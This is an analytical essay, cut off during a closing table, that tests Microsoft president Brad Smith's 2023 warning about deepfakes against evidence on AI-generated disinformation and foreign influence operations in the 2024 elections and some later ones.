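# Brad Smith's May 2023 warning about deepfakes, tested against the 2024 elections

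## What did Brad Smith say in May 2023, and what did it predict?

Brad Smith is the vice chair and president of Microsoft and its most senior spokesman on law and public policy. On 25 May 2023 he gave a speech in Washington about how governments should regulate artificial intelligence, and Reuters reported that his biggest concern about the technology was deepfakes. More people could vote in 2024 than in any earlier year, with elections in India, the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and dozens of other places. In hindsight his remark seems like a warning about those elections, although he never mentions them in Microsoft's transcript of the speech.

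A deepfake is realistic audio, video or imagery made or altered with AI, typically to show a real person saying or doing something that did not happen. A cheap fake is real footage that someone has misleadingly cut, slowed down or labelled, without using AI. Both can be used for disinformation, which is false or misleading content spread to deceive. A foreign cyber influence operation is a state's covert online campaign to shape opinion in another country. It can use deepfakes, but it can also rely on cheap fakes, sham news sites or large numbers of fake social media accounts, and Russia was running such campaigns well before generative AI reached the public. Much of the confusion about what Smith predicted comes from treating deepfakes and influence operations as the same thing.

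### The speech and the headline

*Microsoft President Smith Wants AI Regulator* (Communications Daily, 2023) led with Smith's call for a new federal agency and placed the event at Planet Word, a museum of language. CNN (2023) described the roughly hour-long appearance before members of Congress and civil society groups as "equal parts product pitch and policy proposal". A week earlier, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the Microsoft-backed company behind ChatGPT, had asked a Senate panel for much the same agency and had called AI interference with elections a "significant area of concern".

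Microsoft later released the speech as an episode of Smith's podcast, with a transcript. In *Governing AI*, Smith set out a five-point plan. First, he wanted companies to adopt a risk-management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government standards body. Second and third, he wanted "safety brakes" on AI that runs power grids or water systems, and licences for the most powerful models. The fourth point was transparency, along with computing power for academics, and the fifth was partnership between governments and companies. Smith discussed deepfakes in five sentences near the end of the fourth point. He said Microsoft would have to address "in particular what we worry about most, foreign cyber influence operations", which he said the Russian, Chinese and Iranian governments were already conducting.

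Smith applied the superlative to influence operations, but Reuters attached it to deepfakes when it updated its story later that day, after his speech. An early version by Diane Bartz, *Microsoft chief calls for humans to rule AI, safeguard critical infrastructure*, opened with accountability and safety brakes, quoted Smith only from a blog post, and did not mention a "biggest concern". The update, Bartz (2023), kept the headline but opened by saying that Smith's biggest concern was deepfakes. This was the reporter's paraphrase. The quotation offered in support, two paragraphs down, is the passage about influence operations, printed without the comma after "most". Another copy of the story, Reuters' *Microsoft chief says deep fakes are biggest AI concern* (2023), used the paraphrase as its headline.

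The paraphrase has some basis. Smith moved from deepfakes to influence operations with the words "in particular", and a listener could fairly take him to mean deepfakes used by hostile states. He then went straight on to labelling AI content and preventing deceptive alteration, which are remedies for deepfakes but do little about troll farms. Even on that reading, though, he was ranking only problems of AI-generated content, not comparing deepfakes with runaway AI, job losses or attacks on the power grid.

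The podcast version leaves out the questions Smith took and his answers. He answered Representative Ritchie Torres of New York on competition with China and responded to Altman's suggestion that OpenAI might leave Europe, according to a Bloomberg report that Treasury & Risk ran as *Microsoft Calls for a New U.S. Agency to Regulate AI* (2023). He could have said something blunter about deepfakes then, but Bartz quoted no such remark, and neither CNN nor Bloomberg mentioned deepfakes.

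The wording kept getting stronger as other outlets picked it up. Entrepreneur's *'Biggest Risk of Artificial Intelligence'* turned the concern into a claim that deepfakes are the biggest risk of AI, citing Reuters. That is a different claim from saying that deepfakes are Smith's greatest worry, and his transcript contains neither statement.

### What the white paper adds

Microsoft published a white paper under the same title on the day of the speech. It distinguishes concern about future deepfakes from the existing problem of foreign influence operations more clearly than Smith did aloud. In *Governing AI*, Smith (2023) noted a growing focus on the use of AI to alter content and create deepfakes, and called this "concern about future technology" well placed. He added in brackets that countries were doing too little about foreign influence operations "that are prolific and impactful already".

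Smith's statement was about timing as well as rank, because in May 2023 he thought influence operations were already a danger and deepfakes would become one. He expected the two to combine, since he discussed them together and proposed some of the same tools against both. But he did not say in that passage when they would combine, or claim that influence operations, which by his account were already having an impact without deepfakes, needed them to work.

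### How the warning became attached to 2024

Margaret Brennan connected deepfakes to the elections three days later, when she interviewed Smith on the CBS programme *Face the Nation*. She raised two recent examples. A fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon, possibly made in part with AI, had briefly sent the stock market down that Monday. The Republican National Committee had also released an attack ad that used AI to imagine the aftermath of a Biden victory, with a disclosure in tiny type. Brennan then asked how much of a factor deepfakes and misleading ads would be in the coming presidential election.

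Smith did not give a forecast about deepfakes, though the question invited one. In CBS News' *Full transcript of "Face the Nation," May 28, 2023* (2023), he replied that there was an opportunity to act in 2023 "so that we have guardrails in place for 2024". He then returned to influence operations from Russia, China or Iran that spread information they know to be false, "including using artificial intelligence". His answer was a plan aimed mainly at foreign states, with AI as one of their instruments. It is the nearest thing to an election prediction that Smith made that week, and it contains no figures.

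By the autumn the company was more definite. On 7 November 2023 Smith and Teresa Hutson, in *Microsoft announces new steps to help protect elections*, wrote that several authoritarian states might try to interfere in the 2024 elections, and that they "may combine traditional techniques with AI". Their post introduced a report from Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center (MTAC), the team that tracks state-run influence operations. That report, Microsoft's *Protecting Election 2024 from foreign malign influence* (2023), contains the firmest forecasts in the whole record:

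- Russia, China and Iran were "unlikely to sit out" the US contest, which might become the first presidential election that several authoritarian states tried to influence at the same time.
- Russia was the most committed and capable of them. Russia-affiliated groups would probably use generative AI, having put out increasingly sophisticated videos that imitated real news coverage since at least July 2023.
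- Iran, with fewer resources, would probably act late if it acted at all, and would mix hacking with propaganda.
- China had fake personas posting divisive material about American candidates, so far with little traction.

The MTAC analysts borrowed a distinction from US intelligence. Election *influence* covers any effort by a foreign government to affect an election, including what voters think. Election *interference* is narrower and covers attacks on the technical machinery, such as voter registration. Deepfakes of candidates belong under influence. The analysts also gave reasons to doubt that influence would come easily. Americans had scattered across many platforms, and the new fake networks the analysts had found had either small followings or large ones that were mostly fake. In a follow-up report the next April, seven months before the US vote, Microsoft (2024) expected most fakes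 to be "shallow" and the simplest manipulations to have the most impact. This forecast from Smith's own company was close to the opposite of a warning about deepfakes.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, sounded less worried than Smith. In January 2024 he told an audience in London that election interference had existed before AI and that there were some "decent technical solutions" to disinformation, according to Verdict's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella is sanguine about AI risk to elections*.

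Smith's language grew stronger the following month. On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 companies, including Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI, TikTok and X, announced a joint pledge on election deepfakes. In *Meeting the moment* (2024), a Microsoft blog post for the occasion, Smith wrote of "a growing risk of bad actors using AI and deepfakes to deceive the public". He could now point to cases: voters in New Hampshire had received automated calls in a cloned version of President Biden's voice, deepfake videos of the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had been circulating since December, and a Russian state-sponsored effort had spliced fake audio into genuine news clips. He also described a demonstration in which Microsoft researchers spent less than $20 on computing time to make convincing videos of him giving speeches in Spanish and Mandarin, neither of which he speaks.

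The pledge, the AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), is narrower than the publicity around it. It covers convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that deceptively fake the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other key figures, or that give voters false information about when, where and how to vote. It does not cover AI-written text, and the companies explicitly excluded models meant for research or mainly for business customers. The eight commitments cover marking and detecting AI content, assessing models for abuse, responding to fakes on the companies' platforms, sharing information, publishing policies, consulting outside experts and educating the public. Much of the wording is noncommittal ("seeking to", "working toward", "may include"). The accord is voluntary, and its commitments ran only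 through 2024.

The signatories acknowledged that people can use cheap fakes for similar purposes, and that no combination of technical measures "can fully mitigate" the risk. Smith began his statement for the launch, which the Munich Security Conference (2024) published, by conceding that AI "didn't create election deception". That concession counts against reading him as having predicted a wholly new kind of election.

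### The remedies Smith wanted

Smith proposed labels, provenance data and legislation to address deepfakes, and these proposals changed little between his May 2023 speech and Munich.

Smith based his labelling proposal on banks' duty to "know your customer". He proposed that AI companies should know their cloud and their customers, and that the public should be able to "know the content". In important settings, video or audio that an AI model had produced or altered would carry a label saying so. He expected this to need new legislation. On CBS he suggested that it should be illegal to remove a watermark to deceive or defraud. In November he and Hutson endorsed the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which would ban materially deceptive AI-generated depictions of federal candidates in political ads, with exceptions for parody, satire and newsrooms.

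The technical half of the plan is content provenance, which uses signed metadata to record where a file came from and whether AI made or changed it. Microsoft uses a standard called C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which it founded with Adobe, the BBC, Intel, Sony and Truepic. In rough outline, when someone creates or edits an image, the software records who did it, when, with what tool, and whether AI was involved, then seals the record with a cryptographic signature tied to that exact version of the file. A viewer can later click a pin on the image to read its history. If anyone has altered the image since the signing, the file no longer matches the signature, and the software can flag the change.

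The record is attached to the picture but isn't part of the visible image, so someone can strip it out. That leaves an ordinary unsigned file, like the billions of genuine photographs that never had credentials, so a missing record proves nothing. On television in May 2023, Smith sounded fairly confident, telling Brennan that if the metadata is removed, "we're able to detect it". By Munich, he was writing that provenance "is not sufficient by itself", because bad actors can strip the information. As backups, he wanted an invisible watermark in the image or sound and a fingerprint, which is a short code computed from the content. People can look up the fingerprint in a secure database to recover the lost record.

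These remedies work best on people who use mainstream tools and have some reason to obey the rules. A campaign can sign its real videos, and Microsoft can mark the images its own generator produces. But Smith expected well-resourced states to build their own deepfake tools, and a Russian intelligence service has no reason to sign its forgeries or fear an American advertising law. The remedies therefore suit deepfakes much better than they suit foreign operations, which Smith said worried him most. Against those, the accord relied on detection and shared intelligence, and Smith thought an informed public might be the best defence.

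### Five claims to test

Smith gave no probability or deadline, so his warning cannot be judged right or wrong as a single forecast. His statements and what readers took from the headline contain five claims, each of which can be checked separately against the evidence from 2024.

1. **Foreign states would target the 2024 elections.** Smith stated this, with growing firmness. In the speech he described operations already under way. On CBS he connected them with 2024, and in November he and Hutson wrote that several states might interfere. His Senate testimony of September 2024, Microsoft's *Securing US elections from nation-state adversaries* (2024), treats it as established fact.

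2. **They would use AI to do it.** Smith stated this too, but always as an addition to older methods. "Including using artificial intelligence" and "may combine traditional techniques with AI" are modest phrases. A single well-documented case would nearly satisfy them, so the more interesting matter is how heavily the operations leaned on AI.

3. **Deepfakes would be common.** This is mostly inference. Smith called the problem growing and expanding, and he stressed how cheap the tools were, but he never estimated how many deepfakes there would be or what share of disinformation they would make up.

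4. **Deepfakes would deceive enough voters to matter.** Smith stated the risk and readers supplied the outcome. The accord's signatories wrote that such content "can deceive the public in ways that jeopardize the integrity of electoral processes", and Smith described the New Hampshire calls as "designed to deceive people", as GZERO Media's *Voters beware* reported. Both are statements about capacity or intent. He did not predict that a deepfake would change a result.

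5. **The danger deserved to rank above other AI dangers.** This rests almost entirely on the Reuters paraphrase and its descendants. Smith's other remarks from 2023 point away from any such ranking. At the Aspen Security Forum's *Democracy, Security, and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), in July, he listed influence operations as one of four cyber threats, next to espionage, destructive attacks and ransomware, and said that people should think of them all together. Asked there about keeping AI under human control, he called the fear that machines might destroy humanity one "we absolutely should take to heart". In a CNN interview, which survives here in a repost, The BrandBerries' *We've Got To Keep AI "Under Human Control," Microsoft President Tells CNN*, he said of extinction from AI that he did not think it "imminent". That could explain why a nearer problem would occupy him more in 2023,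 but he did not draw the comparison himself.

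## How much AI-generated disinformation appeared in the 2024 elections?

The third claim depends on how common AI fakes were in 2024. They appeared in most of the countries that held national elections. But where counts also included ordinary falsehoods, AI accounted for at most 7% of the total, and for less than 2% in Bangladesh and India.

### Lists of known cases

*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 known uses of generative AI on WIRED magazine's public list for the 2024 elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote it, had earlier predicted that AI would not cause a flood of political falsehoods, so they had a stake in the answer. They classed a use as deceptive if someone had used AI to make viewers believe something false, such as a clip of a candidate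 saying words they never said. They did not count parody, a chatbot's wrong answer to a voter, or a speech that a candidate had openly translated with AI.

Much of this was ordinary campaigning. Candidates or their supporters were responsible for 22 entries, and in 19 of them they were apparently trying to improve their campaign material rather than deceive voters. A Californian candidate with laryngitis typed out messages and had a clone of his own voice read them at meet-and-greets. In Indonesia, AI-generated cartoon avatars were used to make Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, look likable, and he won the presidency. The avatars were propaganda, but nobody could mistake them for real footage of him. *AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler, 2024), written for the Munich Security Conference, found heavier use of AI in Pakistan, Indonesia and India than in the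 US or Taiwanese cases that had caused alarm, with candidates using it for their own audio and video messages.

Four of the 39 deceptive entries were financial scams that used politicians' faces, leaving 35 attempts at political deception worldwide. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that, for each deceptive entry, hiring a Photoshop expert, video editor or voice actor to make a similar fake without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. One item on WIRED's list was a staged video that used a hired actor and no AI.

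Kapoor and Narayanan made these estimates themselves, and each is the cost of a single fake. A few hundred dollars is still far more than the cost of the audio for the New Hampshire robocall, which took $1 and 20 minutes to make, as Tuquero (2024) reported in *'Not the AI election'* for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. A party or a government would hardly notice the difference, but a teenager would, as would anyone who wanted a thousand versions. Kapoor and Narayanan's result is good evidence that the known fakes did not need AI, but weaker evidence about how many more fakes cheap tools might eventually bring.

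They found the total of 78 surprisingly low and acknowledged that many entries might be missing. But the German Marshall Fund, a think tank that had been collecting cases since September 2023, had only 133. According to Tuquero, most incidents in a third database, compiled by researchers at Purdue University, were satire, followed by fakes meant to damage someone's reputation.

The largest list comes from the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland. In *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), its researchers counted 215 incidents across the 50 countries that held competitive national elections, or about four per country. At least one incident occurred in 80% of the countries. Candidates and parties produced a quarter of the incidents and foreign actors a fifth, while 46% had no known source.

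The panel also classed 69% of the incidents as harmful, compared with the even split in WIRED's data. The two measures differ, since a satirical fake can still do damage. The panel's researchers also worked from media reports (IPIE, 2025) and recorded how those reports portrayed each incident. Journalists have more reason to cover a fabricated scandal than a translated stump speech, so the panel's data may overstate the share of harmful uses.

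The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, reported a much lower figure in May 2024. It found AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, according to TechInformed. That is 17%, but the share among completed elections was higher because the 112 included some that had not yet taken place. CETaS also counted only interference, whereas the IPIE counted every reported political use of AI over the whole year, including harmless ones.

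CETaS then counted individual viral fakes. It confirmed 16 in the British general election of July 2024, according to the IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). It found 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, according to the European Centre for Counterterrorism and Intelligence Studies. Members of the public made most of the misleading British fakes, and many of them said they were joking or trolling, according to The Strategist's *AI disinformation*.

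*AI-Enabled Influence Operations: Safeguarding Future Elections*, a CETaS report published in November 2024, described "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate – volumes" of viral AI disinformation in the US election than in the year's earlier elections. The quotation comes from a summary of the report by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*. The most common type of disinformation was the smear, in which a fake video, image or recording put a candidate in an invented scandal.

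### How four countries in five can mean very little

The IPIE's 80% sounds like an epidemic. Some invented numbers show why it need not be one.

The percentage of elections in which AI fakes appeared doesn't measure how common the fakes were, because a country is counted as soon as it has one. If 50 countries voted and 2,000 misleading posts circulated in each, there would be 100,000 misleading posts in all. If 40 of those countries had ten AI fakes each, a newspaper could truthfully report that AI fakes had appeared in 80% of elections, even though the 400 fakes made up only 0.4% of the misleading posts. If those 40 countries had 1,000 AI fakes each and the total number of misleading posts stayed the same, AI would account for 40% of them, but the newspaper's figure would still be 80%.

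To learn whether deepfakes were common, then, someone has to count the other falsehoods too.

### AI's share of what fact-checkers found

The News Literacy Project, an American nonprofit that teaches people how to judge news, collected 941 viral falsehoods about the US presidential race and found AI in 6% of them, according to *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard*. The share had been similar earlier in the campaign, when the group counted 45 of 672, or 7%, in *Track the trends*. Most of the AI items were wholly fabricated pictures of Donald Trump, Joe Biden or Kamala Harris, such as Trump praying in a church or Harris in communist dress.

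Kapoor and Narayanan report that cheap fakes appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content in the Project's data. Of the 941 falsehoods, 147 were assertions with no image, clip or other evidence. This was the most common tactic in the collection, more than twice as common as AI. The staff chose which viral claims to log, so the 6% describes their collection and not American social media as a whole, but there is no obvious reason they would have missed AI images, since they were looking for them.

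Kapoor and Narayanan cite a ratio of more than twenty cheap fakes to each deepfake for Bangladesh, which voted on 7 January 2024. Such ratios can rest on very small counts. Rahman, Dip and colleagues (2024) gathered 200 reports from four Bangladeshi fact-checking teams over the seven weeks before the vote, which came to 157 false items after they removed duplicates. Three of these (1.9%) were deepfake videos, all amateurish. Doctored images, unrelated clips stitched together and sensational thumbnails on dull videos were far more common. The main opposition party was boycotting the election and the result was never in doubt, so there was little reason to make better fakes.

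Fact-checkers also found little AI-generated disinformation in India's election that spring. One widely shared video appeared to show the home minister, Amit Shah, promising to scrap quotas for disadvantaged castes, but someone had recut old footage with basic editing tools. "Maybe 1% of the content we have seen is AI-generated," said Kiran Garimella, a Rutgers University researcher who studies WhatsApp in India, in Context's *'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India* (2024). Pratik Sinha of the fact-checking site Alt News thought that voters recognised an AI recreation of a dead leader as propaganda but were more likely to believe a real clip with a false label.

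Meta's figure is lower still. Nick Clegg (2024), then the company's president of global affairs, wrote in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation. The figure covers the election periods in ten countries and the European Parliament vote. This is not AI's share of *election* misinformation, because Clegg compared AI content on those topics with fact-checked misinformation of every kind, which would include health scares and celebrity hoaxes. AI's share of misinformation on those topics alone must be higher, but he gave no number from which to work it out. Outsiders can't check the calculation either. Sinha had already urged Meta to publish the data from its fact-checking programme.

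Clegg also disclosed that Meta's image generator had refused 590,000 requests for pictures of Trump, Harris, Biden and the two vice-presidential candidates in the month before the US vote. Not all of the requests were meant to deceive, but they show that people wanted such images. Daniel Schiff, one of the researchers behind the Purdue database, told Tuquero that bans, detection and public warnings had all helped limit the volume. He may be right, but there was no comparable election without those precautions to check this against, and people Meta refused could try another generator.

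Studying WhatsApp requires a different method because its messages are encrypted and even the company can't read them. For *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, Garimella used data donated by about 400 people in rural India, which contained over a million items from more than 1,000 groups. He examined by hand the roughly 2,000 items that WhatsApp had labelled "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023. Fewer than a dozen, or about half a per cent, were AI-generated. They included pictures of an imaginary railway station presented as a new one in Ayodhya and a video of a muscular Hindu monk abusing Muslims, but also soft pornography and inspirational clips.

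That half a per cent is a share of all viral content, true or false. In a separate study, *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp*, Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues (2024) classified just over a quarter of 604 viral messages from an Indian village as misinformation. If the same proportion held among Garimella's 2,000 items, AI would have produced only about 2% of the viral misinformation, even if every AI item was misleading. This is only a rough check, since the villages differ and both samples predate the 2024 campaign, but the result is close to the estimates Indian fact-checkers gave during the election.

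### What the fact-checkers could not see

Donated data covers only a very small part of private messaging. The second WhatsApp study used data from 31 Hindu men from one village in India and 74 university students in Indonesia. WhatsApp's label also appears only after a message has passed through a chain of at least five forwards, so a fake sent to a few family groups on the eve of a vote would probably never receive it.

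Fact-checkers have a similar threshold, because they mostly check what is already spreading. In Bangladesh, Rahman and colleagues noticed fake recordings on Facebook that were presented as leaked phone calls between political figures. None went viral, so no fact-checker examined them and the researchers left them out of their study. It remained unclear whether AI had produced them.

Ordinary falsehoods go unchecked too, so the percentages understate AI's share only if AI fakes go unchecked more often. Among the items they did examine, fact-checkers are unlikely to have mistaken many AI fakes for mislabelled clips, since someone who calls a clip mislabelled has usually found the original. In India, Sinha complained that platforms had put their money into debunking deepfakes and neglected everything else, which would make AI's measured share too high.

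Machine-written text is a much bigger gap in the evidence. Garimella found none in his WhatsApp sample, and suggested that either AI tools still wrote poor Hindi in 2023 or nobody could tell their output from a person's. The second explanation would be stronger for English. A chatbot could have drafted any of the News Literacy Project's 147 bare assertions, and nobody could tell from the post itself. The low percentages therefore describe pictures, sound and video. According to Gilbert + Tobin, CETaS found one US campaign that used AI software to create fake profiles on X, which then wrote posts and liked and reposted one another's. An incident database would record such a network as a single case, even if it produced thousands of posts.

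The IPIE could log only what news outlets had reported, so a country that can afford few fact-checkers, or whose main language few fact-checkers read, will appear to have had less disinformation than it did. Some of the difference CETaS found between the United States and Europe could likewise reflect how many people were looking for disinformation in each place.

### The elections of 2025 and 2026

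Bangladesh voted again on 12 February 2026, after an uprising toppled the government that won in 2024. In the three months around the vote, fact-checkers exposed 72 cases of AI-manipulated content aimed at parties, politicians or the electoral process, according to Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh's 2026 election* (2026). One was a photograph showing a student leader taking tea with the man accused of shooting a well-known activist three days earlier. Forty-seven of the cases targeted the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP), which won by a landslide.

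Going from three cases to 72 overstates the rise, because 20 of the new cases were false quotations on doctored "photocards", the headline-and-logo graphics that Bangladeshi news outlets post. The 2024 study had counted photocards separately from deepfakes. Without them, 52 cases remain. The BNP was also competing this time, which gave people a reason to attack it. There is no total for other falsehoods to set beside the 72 cases, but Dismislab, a Bangladeshi fact-checking group, estimated that AI produced one in three pieces of disinformation in the country in 2025, according to DigiBangla's *AI, Misinformation and the Ballot*. That is far higher than 1.9%, even allowing for a different organisation and method.

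Other tallies from the same campaign are consistent with this. The Daily Star, a Dhaka newspaper, found nearly 97 AI-generated items on Facebook before the vote, according to Global Voices' *The social media battlefield* (2026). Dismislab's researchers also described AI-generated voters, who hardly appear in the 2024 lists and would be missed by a count of faked politicians alone. In *Unlabeled AI-generated media floods election campaigns as platforms fail to enforce rules*, Abrar and Islam give the example of an AI-generated old man in a busy market who says he will vote for the BNP because it will provide him with a family card and a health card.

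In Germany's 2025 election, the increase came partly from a party's own accounts. About 7% of the far-right Alternative für Deutschland's posts on Facebook and Instagram contained AI-generated material, according to Democracy Reporting International, which monitors elections. This figure can't be compared with the fact-checkers' percentages because it is a share of one party's posts, many of which may have deceived nobody. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025), a review of the year for CETaS, reported more sophisticated disinformation that was harder to debunk. If so, counts of debunked items will understate disinformation in later years more than they did in 2024.

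American campaigns had also become bolder about using AI by the time of the 2026 midterms. The American Prospect reported in the spring of 2026 that campaign staff had worried in 2024 about a public backlash if they were caught using it. By the time of the report, the National Republican Senatorial Committee had released a deepfake of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, in which he appeared to read out his own years-old social media posts. The video was labeled "AI Generated" in tiny capitals in a bottom corner. Because the posts were real but the footage of him reading them was fake, a fact-checker would have to decide whether the video belonged in a database of falsehoods.

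## How far did foreign governments rely on AI in 2024?

Russia, Iran and China all ran covert influence operations aimed at Americans in 2024, and all three used AI in some of them. This supports Smith's first two claims but doesn't show how much the operations depended on AI. In the best-documented cases, AI wrote filler for sham news sites and occasionally generated voices, while people did most of the work of getting stories seen.

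### The steps of an operation, and what AI makes cheaper

On 30 October 2024, six days before Americans voted, a website called Patriot Voice claimed that the rapper Sean Combs had paid Kamala Harris's husband $500,000 for a warning about a police raid. Thompson (2024) debunked the story for the fact-checking site Lead Stories in *NO Actual Evidence Rapper P. Diddy Paid Harris and Emhoff $500,000*. The story shows all four steps of an influence operation.

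The operation began with a clip of an anonymous "source" talking in a car. His gestures didn't match his words, and detection tools found substantial evidence that AI had generated the audio. The operators then disguised the clip's origin using Patriot Voice, a site with no named owner and a domain less than three months old. Most of its articles appeared to be stolen from real news sites and reworded by AI, which made it look like a working newsroom. An anonymous pro-Russian account then shared the story with like-minded people who could spread it further. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, whom Thompson consulted, saw signs of Storm-1516, a Russian network that his team had identified in 2023 and that Microsoft later named.

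AI saves money on the first two steps. A synthetic voice can replace an actor with a plausible accent, and a language model can replace the staff needed to write articles for a fake newspaper. AI can also help with the other two steps by writing posts for fake accounts, but Storm-1516 largely handled those without AI. Linvill said the network now relied on real people instead of bots, according to Michigan Public's *Fake videos from Russian propagandists aim to raise tensions* (2024). One of them was an American who ran an X account called AlphaFox. He told CNN that a pro-Kremlin propagandist had paid him $100 to post a fake video of illegal voters and had paid him roughly ten other times, according to Tuquero's *Russian influence operations intensified ahead of Election Day* (2024).

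Kapoor and Narayanan, among others, have argued that distribution is the main limit on disinformation. Falsehoods are already plentiful online, so an operator gains little by making one more. Accounts that people follow and trust are much harder to get. States could also produce disinformation in volume before generative AI. The Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll factory" that targeted the 2016 election, employed 400 people to publish almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*.

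AI makes text and translation easy to produce, which lets an operator run more outlets. Each fake newspaper gives a story another apparently independent source, and the operator has others to use when researchers expose one. John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff who lives in Moscow, has created dozens of sites that pose as American news outlets and carry AI-generated articles, according to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database. The German fact-checkers Correctiv traced more than 100 fake German-language sites, built partly with AI, to Storm-1516, according to EDMO's *Storm-1516*.

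### The DCWeekly test

One of these sites, DCWeekly, posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian operation. Its operators switched to AI on a date that researchers can identify, so its articles from before and after the switch can be compared directly. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analyses the 22,889 articles it published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied stories almost word for word, mainly from The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From then on the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures often still matched a story published elsewhere the same day.

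The operators carelessly left evidence of their method in the articles. One article included a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Others included remarks about the slant the operators had requested, such as favouring Republicans and Trump, and some showed that the model had scored source stories for importance.

Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Output had slumped in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier months before that as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the effect. They also found that the articles covered a wider range of topics. For each article they calculated the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic *i*. Entropy is zero for an article on a single topic and rises as the text spreads over more topics. With 28 topics, the average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, though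 the paper calls it almost double. Entropy here measures the mix within each article, which is not quite the same as the variety of the whole site.

To find out whether quality had suffered, the researchers ran a survey experiment with 880 American adults. It used 20 articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed with an article's thesis and how credible they found the site. Both sets were persuasive. The older articles were slightly more so, but the difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in credibility (p = 0.513).

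So AI let this operator publish more, with no measurable loss of persuasiveness. However, the study had no comparison site, and Wack and colleagues acknowledge that something else inside the operation could have changed at the same time. The earlier method, copying and pasting, also took very little effort. AI added original wording, a chosen slant, and translations from Russian.

More articles did not necessarily mean more readers, either. DCWeekly's best-known falsehood was that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media posts repeated it, and so did JD Vance, then a senator, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026). The researchers think the rewritten news mostly served as a backdrop for carefully crafted false stories like this one. If they are right, AI made the disguise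 easier to produce, but people still had to spread the story.

### What Smith told the Senate

Smith testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 September 2024, 48 days before the vote. Microsoft's written testimony describes operations by all three governments, and most of those operations did not need AI.

Iran combined propaganda with hacking. In June an Iranian group broke into a political operative's personal account and used it to send a phishing email to someone on a presidential campaign, which Microsoft's software blocked. Another group got into an account at a county government in a swing state, though Microsoft did not know whether that was related to the election. China's fake accounts mostly posed as conservative voters. They now posted short clips edited from mainstream news instead of their own memes, which had largely failed in the previous election. Some clips attacking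 the Biden administration drew hundreds of thousands of views.

Russia reached the largest audiences, using conventionally filmed videos in which actors staged false scenes. Smith listed three from Storm-1516. A May video of supposed Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump received several million impressions. A late August video of supposed Harris supporters attacking a Trump supporter received at least five million. A September video of a woman claiming that Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run reportedly had more than two million views within a week. An impression is one appearance of a post on someone's screen, so five million impressions means fewer than five million people, many of whom may have scrolled past.

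Smith wrote that AI had so far proved "less impactful than many had feared". Microsoft had detected many cases of states using generative AI maliciously, but had seen no "impactful use" of it in the US campaign. Kent Walker of Google told the same hearing that AI had not yet brought "a sea change" in such attacks, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024).

Microsoft issued the original warning and supplies much of the evidence for judging it. It sells AI, which gives it a reason to play down AI's effects, and security products, which give it a reason to play up foreign threats. Google also sells both. US intelligence sells neither, and it reached much the same conclusion five days later.

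ODNI, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, found in its *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) that generative AI was helping to "improve and accelerate aspects" of foreign operations but had not revolutionised them. Russia had produced the most AI content about the election, in text, images, audio and video, though it had released and spread this material to varying degrees. Iran used AI to write posts and fake news articles in English and Spanish. China used AI news anchors and profile pictures to stir up arguments over drugs, immigration and abortion, but not to sway the result. The analysts thought the danger depended on whether foreign operators could get round the restrictions on AI tools undetected, build good models of their own, and target and spread what they made. Connecticut Public (2024) reported that an official told journalists "information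 operations are the threat, and AI is an enabler," which is the order in which Smith had put them in May 2023.

OpenAI's reports from 2024 are consistent with this. In May the company said it had disrupted five covert operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, which had used its models to do things like write comments, translate articles and debug code. By October it had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that year, some of them run by hackers, and had seen no evidence that its models had given them a breakthrough in building viral audiences. These counts would not include a group that ran a freely downloadable model on its own servers, because OpenAI can only see what people do with its own products.

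### The last 48 hours

At the hearing Smith also made his most specific forecast, telling the senators, "The most perilous moment will come I think 48 hours before the election." He cited Slovakia, where a fake recording of a party leader had come out two days before the 2023 vote. US agencies publicly attributed four videos to Russia in the two weeks before the 2024 American election.

| Appeared | What the video claimed to show | Method | US attribution |
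|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October | Someone ripping up Trump ballots in Pennsylvania | Staged | 25 October |
| 30 October | An insider describing the Combs bribe | AI-generated voice over footage of a man in a car | 1 November |
| 31 October | Haitian immigrants voting repeatedly in Georgia | Staged | 1 November |
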